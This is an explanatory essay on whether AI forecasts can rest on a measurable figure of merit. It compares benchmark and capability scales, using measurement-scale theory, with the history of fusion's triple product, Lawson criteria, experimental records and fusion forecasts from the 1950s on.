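# Can AI timelines be anchored to a physical figure of merit, as fusion progress was?

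## What a figure of merit is and what a forecast needs from it

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, releases energy when light atomic nuclei join. Physicists have worked since the 1950s to get more energy out of it than they put in. They judge their progress largely by the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and the time for which it holds its heat. For fuel at a given temperature, they can calculate the triple product at which the reaction would release as much energy as was used to heat it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have no measure or target as settled as this. Several measures of AI progress are rising steeply, and forecasters have extended some of these trends to the year in which AI might transform the economy or take over scientific research. The question is whether any of these trends can anchor a date as a physical quantity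 would, and whether the triple product ever did that for fusion.

A figure of merit is a single number that people use to compare systems and track progress toward a goal. Battery life is one for laptops. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), a compilation of experimental results, recommends the triple product because it is a single value that anyone can compare across experiments and plot against the date. But a single number has to leave things out. A processor's clock rate, for example, ranks chips of the same design well enough but is misleading when the designs differ.

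A threshold is the value of the measure at which the forecaster expects the outcome to happen. A trend is the measure's path over time, which gives a rate.

### Distance, speed and the place of the town

A car is 120 km from a town and travels at 60 km/h, so it arrives in two hours. That small forecast uses a measure (position along the road), a rate (the speed) and the threshold's place on the same scale (the town is at kilometre 120 of the same road). In general, for steady progress:

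time remaining = (threshold − present value) ÷ rate

Errors in the three ingredients affect the forecast by different amounts. If the speedometer is wrong by a tenth, the arrival time moves by about twelve minutes. If the town could be anywhere between 60 and 600 km away, the drive could take one hour or ten, and the driver can't narrow that range with a better speedometer or an excellent record of progress.

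When a measure grows exponentially, the time left to reach a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold ÷ present value). A threshold ten times higher than expected adds only 3.3 doublings, which is 20 months if the measure doubles every six months. A moderate error in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast less when growth is fast. But if nobody knows whether the threshold is ten times the present value or a million times, the same trend gives anything from 20 months to ten years.

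In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for a forecast of this kind about AI. He compared it to predicting when a pan of water will bubble. The water has warmed from 70° Fahrenheit to 150° and shows no sign of bubbling, but it will bubble at 212°. He also gave the real example of early 2020, when few people had COVID-19 and hospitals were quiet, but the growth in case counts was enough to warn of an emergency that did not yet feel near.

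The water example depends on people having boiled water before. They knew that temperature was the quantity to measure and that water boils at 212°F, and physics gives the correction for altitude (in Denver, it boils at about 203°F). Karnofsky had no equivalent for AI. He found no metric of how transformative AI is that climbs from year to year, and he could think of no way to chart AI's "impressiveness" that experts would not fiercely dispute. He instead looked for underlying quantities that do change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and argued separately for the level at which they would matter.

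### Four tests

A measure can record progress faithfully and still be useless for dating anything. Four questions sort the useful ones from the rest:

1. Does someone other than the forecaster measure the number?
2. Does theory tie the number to the outcome?
3. Do people know the threshold in advance, in the same units as the measure?
4. What must still happen after the measure crosses the threshold?

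A forecast needs a figure of merit that is independent of the forecaster's opinion. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) include only values that experimenters measured or inferred and then published in the peer-reviewed literature, and they flag the exceptions. Experimenters still report on their own machines, but outsiders can check how they got the number. Karnofsky, by contrast, found that one AI researcher would call a new result huge while another called the same result a minor advance. A chart of impressiveness drawn by either researcher would only plot that researcher's opinion. Even when every number is honestly reported, a forecaster can compromise independence, though less seriously, by choosing from many possible charts the one that supports their date.

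The demand for theory is harder to meet. Two quantities can rise together for years without one determining the other, and extrapolation goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect AI to pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on at even intervals up to work worthy of a Nobel Prize, which would make forecasting easy. Computers beat the best human chess players in the 1990s, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs. If AI instead came to match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might show no sign of doing science until very late. Similarly, someone who had never seen a child grow up would struggle to tell that an eight-year-old was a third of the way to being able to found a company.

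The threshold must be set in advance, so that a milestone isn't identified only after it has been passed. It must also be in the same units as the measure. If the measure and the outcome are in different units, somebody has to convert between them, and the conversion adds an error that the trend line doesn't show. The source of the threshold matters too, since it can be a physical property, like the boiling point of water, or a rule set by a legislature, like a speed limit. Both are exact, but exceeding a speed limit leads to a fine without changing how the car behaves.

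The last question is how reaching the milestone relates to the effects people care about. Wurzel and Hsu warn in the abstract of their original paper that the Lawson criterion, the physical condition behind the triple product, is only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept becomes a commercial energy source. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2025) raise a parallel point about AI in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They summarise work on bottlenecks by the economist Ben Jones, according to which innovation would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results, even with unlimited machine intelligence. A forecast of when a capability will arrive therefore doesn't establish when its effects will follow, and estimating the gap between the two dates needs its own evidence.

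### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All of this assumes that subtracting one value of the measure from another gives a meaningful result, which is true of kilometres but not of many other numbers. A measure that meets this condition has at least an interval scale, a term introduced in 1946.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that their dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose own loudness scale the committee had critically examined, proposed several kinds of measurement, each defined by how far one can alter the numbers without losing information. The three kinds that matter for forecasting rank above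 his lowest, the nominal scale, which uses numbers only as labels, like those on footballers' shirts.

| Scale | Temperature example | Changes that lose nothing | A claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Cold, warm and hot, numbered 1, 2 and 3 | Any that keep the order | "Today is hotter than yesterday" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | "It warmed more this week than last" |
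| Ratio | Kelvin | Multiplying by a positive constant | "This gas is twice as hot as that one" |

On an interval scale, a unit means the same amount everywhere, but there is no true zero. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the standard example that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. The ratio of the two temperatures is 2 in Celsius, 1.63 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.10 in kelvin (333 to 303). Only the kelvin ratio describes the objects, because only kelvin starts from absolute zero. Ratios of intervals are the same in all three units, so a rise from 30°C to 60°C is twice a rise from 30°C to 45°C whichever unit is used.

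Whether we can say that progress is accelerating depends on the type of scale. Suppose a system scores 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which looks like acceleration, while taking logarithms gives 0, 0.69 and 1.10, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions put the years in the same order. If the scores carry only order, the versions are equally valid and there is no fact about whether progress sped up. On an interval scale there is such a fact. Acceleration means that the later gain exceeds the earlier one, (x₃ − x₂) > (x₂ − x₁), and replacing every x by ax + b, where a is positive, multiplies both sides by a and preserves the inequality.

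A claim of exponential growth requires slightly more. An interval scale can show whether successive gains grow by a constant factor, as they do in the series 1, 2, 4, 8. Adding 10 to each number, which an interval scale permits, gives 11, 12, 14 and 18. The gains are still 1, 2 and 4, but the values no longer double. So an interval scale is enough to identify the shape of an exponential, but "it doubles every seven months" needs a ratio scale. Stevens likewise thought logarithms proper only on ratio scales, and this rule covers any chart with a logarithmic axis.

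Stevens admitted that psychologists routinely average ordinal data. He put the word "illegal" in quotation marks when he applied it to the practice, and he conceded that it often gives useful results. The results are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. This is a fair defence of rough work near the middle of a well-studied scale, but a weaker defence of extrapolation, which goes beyond the end of the scale, where nobody has compared the steps.

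### What there is to measure in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions. Training sets the parameters by running the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its answers. Researchers usually test the trained model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores run from 0% to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a score depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the ability of the model. If a benchmark is far too hard or too easy, all models score near 0% or near 100%, and the scores no longer show real differences between them.

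Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classifies AI measurements by Stevens's scale types. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal. A hypothetical capability score, fitted to results from many tests, would be on an interval scale. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales, which have a true zero. Perrier adds that one model may beat another at some tasks and lose at others, in which case even a single ranking may not exist.

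Researchers in educational testing have long disagreed about whether fitted scores form an interval scale, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes both sides. Some hold that the scores have meaningful units, because a gap between two students corresponds to a definite ratio in their odds of answering correctly. Others reply that stretching or squeezing the fitted scale in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. The second view is a problem for forecasting, because this kind of stretching and squeezing turned steady progress into acceleration above.

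The worry has practical consequences. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, which requires estimating how much the price rises with each unit of capability. Its audit compared a capability scale based on ten benchmarks with one that left out six suspect ones. The two scales ranked 496 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, yet leaving out the six benchmarks halved the typical rise in price per unit of capability. The measured gain in capability among the models on sale barely changed, so not every magnitude depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks, but the rank correlation could not show which ones did.

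Safety rules have begun to use the same kind of number. Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI that leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to make such language testable by choosing a benchmark, fitting a trend line to each company's scores, and checking whether a model has made progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This is an improvement on "substantially", and the paper acknowledges that benchmark scores are imperfect and only the best viable option at present. But "five times faster" compares two differences, so the result depends on the scale used for the scores. If a score goes from 10 to 11 in one quarter and from 11 to 16 in the next, progress is five times faster in the second quarter. With the scores squared, the factor is 6.4, and with their square roots it is 4.4,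 which is below the threshold. The rule is also a speed limit in the sense above, because people chose the factor of five.

Thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water to fix their scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares this to using people as the fixed points for AI, and records the obvious objection that a common scale would be wishful thinking because tasks that are hard for people may be easy for AI, and vice versa. The measures that forecasters use (training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and measures of real work and of research speed) address this problem in different ways.

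### The outcome that forecasters want to date

The outcome is usually called transformative AI, broadly AI whose effects on the economy or on research would rival an industrial revolution, but more specific definitions differ. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and a third covers anything between a narrow task and superintelligence. The paper proposes separate levels instead, and its historical examples show how much those levels could differ. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war without changing most work, electricity reached nearly every industry, and the industrial revolution altered the course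 of economic growth.

Later writers added more. By 2021 Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Agrawal and colleagues asked the economists at their 2025 conference to assume what Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

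One trend line would cross these thresholds in different years, and the thresholds also differ in kind. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* page points out that the term refers to effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. Amodei's data centre describes a capability, which a good enough test of AI models could in principle detect. An industrial revolution would show up in output and living standards, which no benchmark measures, so a forecaster who starts from benchmark scores has to work out how they translate into those effects.

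## The fusion triple product and its record since the 1950s

The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to form a helium nucleus and a neutron, releasing 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 MeV and has an electric charge, so a magnetic field can keep it inside the fuel, where it gives up its energy as heat. The neutron has no charge and escapes with the remaining 14.1 MeV, four fifths of the total.

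Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only when the fuel is extremely hot. At such temperatures the electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. Physicists measure plasma temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius, and a reactor would work best somewhere between 10 and 20 keV.

There are two main ways to keep such a plasma together. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields hold a thin plasma away from the walls while particle beams or electromagnetic waves heat it. The most successful machine of this kind is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that came out of the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In laser fusion, lasers compress a fuel capsule about the size of a peppercorn, either by striking it directly or by heating a metal case around it that bathes it in X-rays. Only the fuel's inertia then holds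 it together, for less than a billionth of a second. Researchers try to ignite a hot spot at the centre, from which the burn spreads into the denser fuel around it.

### Lawson's power balance

In 1955 John Lawson, a young engineer at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated how hard it would be to produce power from fusion. His colleagues were optimistic, and he wanted to check for himself, according to *Lawson's magic formula*, a short history by ITER, the organisation building the world's largest tokamak. His report stayed secret until 1957.

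Lawson concluded that a "useful" reactor would need a gain of more than 2. Gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma. Suppose heating the plasma takes one unit of energy and fusion releases two. All three units leave the plasma, and if the plant can turn a third of them into useful energy, it gets back the one unit it spent on heating. With any lower gain, it would recover less energy than it spent.

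Lawson found that the gain depends on the temperature and on the density multiplied by the duration of the pulse. He ignored the heat that a plasma loses by conduction, which Wurzel and Hsu include. In their version of the calculation, one cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons, all at temperature T.

1. **Fusion power.** Any deuterium nucleus can meet any tritium nucleus, so the number of reactions per second is (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩. The last factor, the reactivity, depends only on temperature. With an energy E from each reaction, the fusion power is n²⟨σv⟩E/4.
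2. **Heating.** The helium nuclei leave a fraction f of that power in the plasma, where f is 3.5/17.6, or about 0.2. By the definition of gain, the external heaters supply the fusion power divided by Q.
3. **Radiation.** Electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. This costs the plasma Cn²√T, where C is a known constant.
4. **Conduction.** The plasma holds thermal energy of 3nT. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time in which that much energy would leak out, so the leak is 3nT/τ per second.

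If the temperature is steady, heating equals losses:

(f + 1/Q) × n²⟨σv⟩E/4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

nτ = 3T ÷ [(f + 1/Q)⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T]

The right-hand side depends only on the temperature and the gain. Each combination of the two therefore requires a single value of density times confinement time, and these requirements are the Lawson criteria. Ignition is the case in which the helium nuclei supply all the heating, so the external heaters are off and 1/Q is zero.

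The bracket also implies a minimum temperature for ignition, which Lawson was the first to find. Below 4.3 keV, the plasma loses more energy through radiation than the helium nuclei supply. Raising the density does not bring it closer to igniting, because both the heating and the radiation loss grow with the square of the density. Holding the heat for longer does not help either.

### The least demanding temperature

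Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product:

nTτ = 3T² ÷ [(f + 1/Q)⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T]

The required triple product is lowest at about 14 keV. Radiation losses there are about 6% of the heating from helium nuclei, so the requirement mostly follows T²/⟨σv⟩, where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity. As the plasma gets hotter, the reactivity rises faster than T² up to about 14 keV and more slowly above it, so the requirement falls and then climbs again.

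The required product of density and confinement time is lowest at about 26 keV, while the required triple product is lowest at a lower temperature. The lower temperature is preferable because plasma pressure, which is proportional to density times temperature (nT), is limited. According to the University of Texas' *Lawson Criterion*, a page of course notes, operators can vary density and temperature widely, but the plasma becomes unstable if their product exceeds a ceiling. With nT at that ceiling, the best temperature is the one that minimizes the required triple product.

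At 14 keV, the formula requires a triple product of 0.46 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre for a gain of 1 (breakeven), about 0.8 × 10²¹ for a gain of 2, about 1.9 × 10²¹ for a gain of 10, and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition. The triple product is on a ratio scale, but it isn't proportional to the gain people want, which rises much faster. Doubling the triple product from breakeven raises the gain to only a little over 2, but increasing it by about half from the value for a gain of 10 leads to ignition, where the gain is infinite.

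A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV that holds its heat for 2 seconds has a triple product of 10²⁰ × 15 × 2, or 3 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre. That just passes the ignition requirement, which is almost the same at 15 keV as at 14.

But the formula assumes pure fuel with the same temperature and density throughout. Real plasmas contain impurities that radiate, and they are hottest and densest in the middle, where experimenters usually quote their values. *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019) allows for the uneven profile and puts the requirement for a power plant at about 5 × 10²¹. If the figures in the example were central values, the plasma would not meet this requirement.

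The best pulse at the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in Britain, came in 1997. It had a third of the example's density, a quarter of its confinement time and nearly twice its temperature, so its triple product was 4.7 × 10²⁰, about a sixth of the example's. The designers of ITER, the tokamak now under construction in France, project the same density as the example, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, for a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹.

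### The record by date

Wurzel and Hsu published the most complete record in 2022 and updated it in 2025. They accept a triple product only if all three factors come from the same shot or from closely reproduced shots, because combining the best temperature from one day with the best confinement from another would describe a plasma that never existed. The table below shows how the record for magnetic confinement grew, using values from their 2025 update. All the machines are tokamaks except ZETA, an earlier British device.

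| Year | Machine | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.95 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
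| 1991 | JET | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

ZETA was about 500,000 times short of breakeven, so physicists knew the threshold long before they had a machine anywhere near it. They didn't always know how hot their plasmas were. ZETA was one of several early experiments that seemed to show hot plasma and neutrons from fusion. As Wurzel recounts, the physicists soon realised that the reactions came from small unstable regions, and a spell of pessimism followed. So when Soviet physicists reported 1 keV in the T-3 tokamak in 1968, more than ten times the previous best, few outsiders believed them. A British team took a laser system to Russia that autumn, measured the plasma and confirmed the result. (The 1 keV was the temperature of the electrons. The nuclei, whose temperature counts for fusion, were at about 0.3 keV.)

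Other countries then rushed to build tokamaks. Between T-3 and the record set by the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton in 1995, the triple product rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. The doubling time lengthened from about 11 months between 1969 and 1978 to about four years between 1984 and 1995. No tokamak has beaten TFTR since. The best tokamak result of this century in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 2.2 × 10²⁰, from JET in 2021, which is little more than a quarter of the record.

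Splitting the rise into its factors helps explain the slowdown. From T-3 to TFTR, the density tripled, the temperature rose about 140-fold and the confinement time rose about 90-fold. TFTR's 43 keV was already well above the optimum temperature, so further progress had to come from density and confinement. ITER's projected triple product is about nine times TFTR's, with less than half the temperature and 13 times the confinement time. Larger tokamaks hold their heat for longer but cost more. Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly blame the slowdown on cost, and they put ITER's cost at more than $25 billion.

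The flat record partly reflects a change of aims. JET's 2021 and 2023 campaigns tested long pulses and ways of running ITER, and Wurzel and Hsu point out that they were not designed to set a triple-product record. They did set records for the fusion energy released in one shot, first 59 and then 69 million joules. A plasma that burns steadily for several seconds is progress toward a power plant, but the triple product doesn't include the burn's duration. Its τ measures how quickly heat leaks out, and a plasma with a τ of a quarter of a second can run for many seconds if the heaters stay on.

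Newer designs have recently repeated the tokamaks' steep early gains. The company TAE Technologies confines plasma in a self-generated magnetic field, and its machines' triple product rose from 4.0 × 10¹⁵ in 2017 to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2021, a 58-fold increase. Zap Energy, which drives a large current through a thin column of plasma, went from 2.2 × 10¹⁷ in 2018 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. Both are still hundreds of times or more below breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu find that fusion concepts advance quickly at first and slow down as they approach breakeven.

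These newer values are also less certain than the older ones. For Zap Energy's machine, Wurzel and Hsu had to assume a confinement time of one millionth of a second, based on how long the plasma takes to flow through the device, and they say this assumption needs further study. In other cases they could check the value well. They calculated 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for Tokamak Energy's ST40 machine from the temperature, density, stored energy and heating power the company had published, and this agreed with the company's own figure. They also warn that advocates of a concept sometimes overstate its triple product, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time.

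Laser shots have much higher triple products. The Nova laser in California reached 2.5 × 10²⁰ in 1994, and its successor, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), reached 1.1 × 10²² in 2014 and 1.7 × 10²² in 2017. The 2017 value is almost six times the ignition requirement in the formula above, yet the shot released only 3% as much energy as the lasers delivered. Its plasma was at 4.5 keV, barely hot enough for ignition even in theory, and less than 1% of the laser energy ends up in the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu therefore draw a separate ignition line for lasers, which also varies with temperature.

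In August 2021 a NIF shot at 10.9 keV crossed that line and released about 25 times as much fusion energy as the 2017 shot. Its triple product, 1.6 × 10²², was slightly lower than the 2017 shot's because the burning fuel blew apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu end the laser series with this shot and track later ones by their gain. Some of those later shots have passed breakeven.

Combining the two editions of the dataset also creates a spurious jump in the laser results. In 2022 Wurzel and Hsu divided the measured burn duration by three, because only part of it helps to ignite the fuel. In 2025 they kept the measured duration and tripled the threshold instead. The affected shots therefore have values three times higher in the newer tables, although they are no closer to ignition.

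### Equal triple products, unequal gains

In the Lawson criteria, density and confinement time appear only as a product, so more of one makes up for less of the other. ITER and SPARC, a smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, both aim for a temperature of 20 keV. SPARC's projected density is four times ITER's and its confinement time about a fifth, so their triple products are close, at 6.2 × 10²¹ for SPARC and 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER. NIF's 2021 shot combined a much higher density with a much shorter confinement time. Its fuel was over 100 billion times as dense as ITER's will be and held together for less than a ten-billionth of a second.

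Temperature can't be traded off in this way. The example plasma above, at 15 keV with a confinement time of 2 seconds, has the same triple product as one of equal density at 3 keV with a confinement time of 10 seconds. The first can ignite, at least in the idealised formula, but the second can't because it is below 4.3 keV. Wurzel and Hsu write that temperature "should be carefully scrutinized when evaluating any triple-product claim".

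MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, uses a huge electric current to crush a metal cylinder around magnetised, preheated fuel. In 2018 one shot reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, which on a chart of triple product against date falls on the line for a gain of 1 in a magnetic machine. But that line is drawn for a temperature of about 20 keV, and the MagLIF plasma was at 2.6 keV. Its triple product was high because its density times confinement time, 4.3 × 10²⁰, was above even ITER's projected value. The shot also used pure deuterium, so there is no measured deuterium-tritium gain to compare with its position on the chart.

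TFTR's record is misleading for the opposite reason. Its plasma was too hot. The record shot produced 2.8 million watts of fusion power from 17 million watts of heating, a gain of 0.16. (Wurzel and Hsu date it to 17 February 1995 in their table but to 1996 in their text.) In October 1997 JET produced 16 million watts from 26 million watts of heating, a gain of 0.63, which is still the best of any tokamak. TFTR's record shot therefore had 1.7 times the triple product of JET's shot but about a quarter of the gain. Even among TFTR's own shots, the highest gain, 0.28 in May 1994, came with a triple product a third below the machine's record.

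Wurzel and Hsu attribute the mismatch to TFTR's temperature. For deuterium and tritium, a higher triple product should mean a higher gain only between about 10 and 30 keV. At TFTR's 43 keV, the triple product still rises in proportion to temperature, but the reactivity rises more slowly. The formula also assumes that nuclei and electrons are equally hot, and in TFTR's record shot the electrons were at only 12 keV. A chart of density times confinement time against temperature avoids both errors because each point on it corresponds to one gain, but it has no axis for the date.

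Even the confinement time has more than one definition. While a plasma is warming up, some of the heating power raises its temperature and the rest replaces heat that leaks away. The teams at JET and at JT-60U, a large Japanese tokamak, subtract the power that raises the temperature before they calculate the confinement time, which makes it longer, but the TFTR team, like Lawson, did not. *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 36* (August 1996), from QST, the Japanese research organisation that publishes the machine's results, announced the world's highest triple product, 1.5 × 10²¹ at 45 keV. Wurzel and Hsu's tables list what appears to be the same shot at 5.1 × 10²⁰.

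At the density in those tables, the Japanese figure implies a confinement time of about 0.77 seconds, but Wurzel and Hsu use 0.26. If the definition explains the whole gap, about two thirds of the heating power was still warming the plasma. JT-60U's result was almost double TFTR's entry in the tables by the Japanese convention, but about a third lower by the TFTR convention. Wurzel and Hsu chose the TFTR convention so that a gain of 1 means the same thing in every magnetic machine.

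Reported gains need a similar check. QST's *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 39* (1996) announced a gain of 1.05 on 31 October 1996, just past breakeven. This was an "equivalent" gain, a calculation of what the plasma would have produced with tritium in it. For another JT-60U shot, at about 15 keV, QST gives an equivalent gain of 0.73 and states its assumption that deuterium beams enter a plasma of half deuterium and half tritium. Wurzel and Hsu's chart of gain omits both figures because it includes only fusion energy that experiments actually released.

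## Fusion forecasts compared with the triple-product record

Fusion researchers have a better record of their own progress than almost anyone else working on an unfinished technology, but it did not keep their forecasts realistic. From the 1950s to about 2000, the predicted wait for fusion mostly lengthened, when it should have shortened as plasmas came closer to ignition.

### Forecasts from 1951 to 1990

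*Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes the timetable of Lyman Spitzer, the physicist who started fusion research at Princeton in 1951. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected to have Model C, in effect a prototype power reactor, running at 100 million degrees within a decade. He had some reason for optimism, because physicists had built a fission reactor only four years after discovering fission. But he assumed that the particles in a plasma move independently, and real plasmas churned and leaked. Wurzel and Hsu report a triple product of 1.0 × 10¹⁴ for Model C in 1969. The ignition requirement, 2.9 × 10²¹, is almost 30 million times higher. Spitzer drew up his plan four years before Lawson's calculation, so he had no triple product to check it against.

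In February 1968, David J. Rose predicted that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. That would have put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. The T-3 tokamak, the best machine at the time, was about 150,000 times short of ignition.

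The most careful early forecast is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It gave five schedules, called Logics, instead of one date. With maximum effort (Logic V), a demonstration power plant might run around 1990, for $20.1 billion in 1978 dollars. Logic IV aimed at the early to mid-1990s for $14.8 billion, Logic III at 1998 for $15.5 billion and Logic II at 2005 for $16.2 billion. Logics II and III cost more than Logic IV because the laboratories' running costs continued for longer. Logic I funded research at an arbitrary level, and the planners warned that a practical fusion power system might then never be built.

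Physics could also move the dates, but by less than the choice of budget, which moved them from 1990 to never. Within Logic III, the planners had an optimistic option that ended in 1995 and a pessimistic one that ended in 2005, depending on how a 1979 review of tokamaks turned out.

Congress chose none of the four schedules that had a date. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) reported that funding had fallen to less than half its 1977 level. Since its programme began, the United States had spent about $11 billion, in 1990 dollars, of the $36 billion that ERDA had thought necessary. Logic III called for four large tokamaks in succession. The first, TFTR, started up in 1982, about a year late, and nobody built the other three.

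The 1976 dates are hard to mark right or wrong because their funding condition was never met. TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 offer a partial check, since they were funded. Their designers meant them to reach breakeven or, for JT-60, its equivalent without tritium. TFTR and JET never reached it in real deuterium-tritium shots, so ERDA's schedules were probably somewhat optimistic even for a fully funded programme.

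In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration reactor by 2000, but never provided the funds. The *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) gave the official goal as the "scientific and technological base" for fusion energy, rather than a power station. In 1990 Baldwin and colleagues made a power station the goal again, with a date of 2020, provided that budgets rose to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. In 1996 Congress cut the fusion budget by $100 million.

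### The gap shrank and the wait grew

The table pairs each of these forecasts, and one from the late 1990s, with the best magnetic-confinement result from about the same time in Wurzel and Hsu's tables.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Wait (years) | Best triple product (keV s per m³) | Times short of ignition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer | Prototype reactor | 10 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ (1957) | 3 million |
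| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 25–35 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ (1969) | 150,000 |
| 1976 | ERDA | Demonstration plant, if funded | 14–29 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
| 1990 | Baldwin and colleagues | Demonstration plant, if funded | 30 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ (1984) | 24 |
| 1998 | Kulcinski | Commercially acceptable product | At least 50 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ (1995) | 4 |

These forecasts are for different outcomes, and a commercial product should come later than a demonstration plant. But forecasts of commercial fusion alone show the same pattern over a shorter period. A US committee chaired by John Holdren put it 25 to 40 years away in 1989, Colombo and Farinelli said 40 or 50 years in 1992, and Kulcinski said at least 50 in 1998. The record triple product rose more than sixfold in those nine years. In *Fusion power's future*, published in Physics Today, a physicist with 60 years in the field recalled that the reactor was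 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old.

The commercial forecasts come from *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), which collected statements from 45 publications between 1985 and 2022. The paper fitted curves to the predicted waits and concluded that the joke about fusion always being decades away is "technically speaking" wrong. On its curve, a demonstration plant was 19.3 years away in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. Adding each wait to the year of its estimate gives expected dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the date slipped by almost three decades between about 1993 and 2013, then stayed the same through 2023.

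The data don't support a much stronger conclusion. About a dozen of the 45 entries that the review counts as forecasts are versions of the joke itself. Another entry, recorded as a forecast of 50 years, is a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The straight-line trends toward shorter waits are not statistically significant, although the curved ones are.

### ITER, SPARC and the private companies

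ITER's successive schedules are a cleaner test because they all concern one project. In 1990 Baldwin and colleagues hoped it would operate soon after 2000. The 1997 design was for a 1,500-megawatt machine that would ignite, cost $10 billion and be ready in 2008. The United States then withdrew, and the remaining partners settled on a smaller machine at about half the cost. In *What will we learn from ITER?* (2005), Lister and Weisen expected construction to take ten years and cost roughly €500 million a year. Work began in 2006, with completion due in 2016. Wurzel and Hsu, following the ITER Organization's 2024 schedule, now date ITER's projected triple product to 2039.

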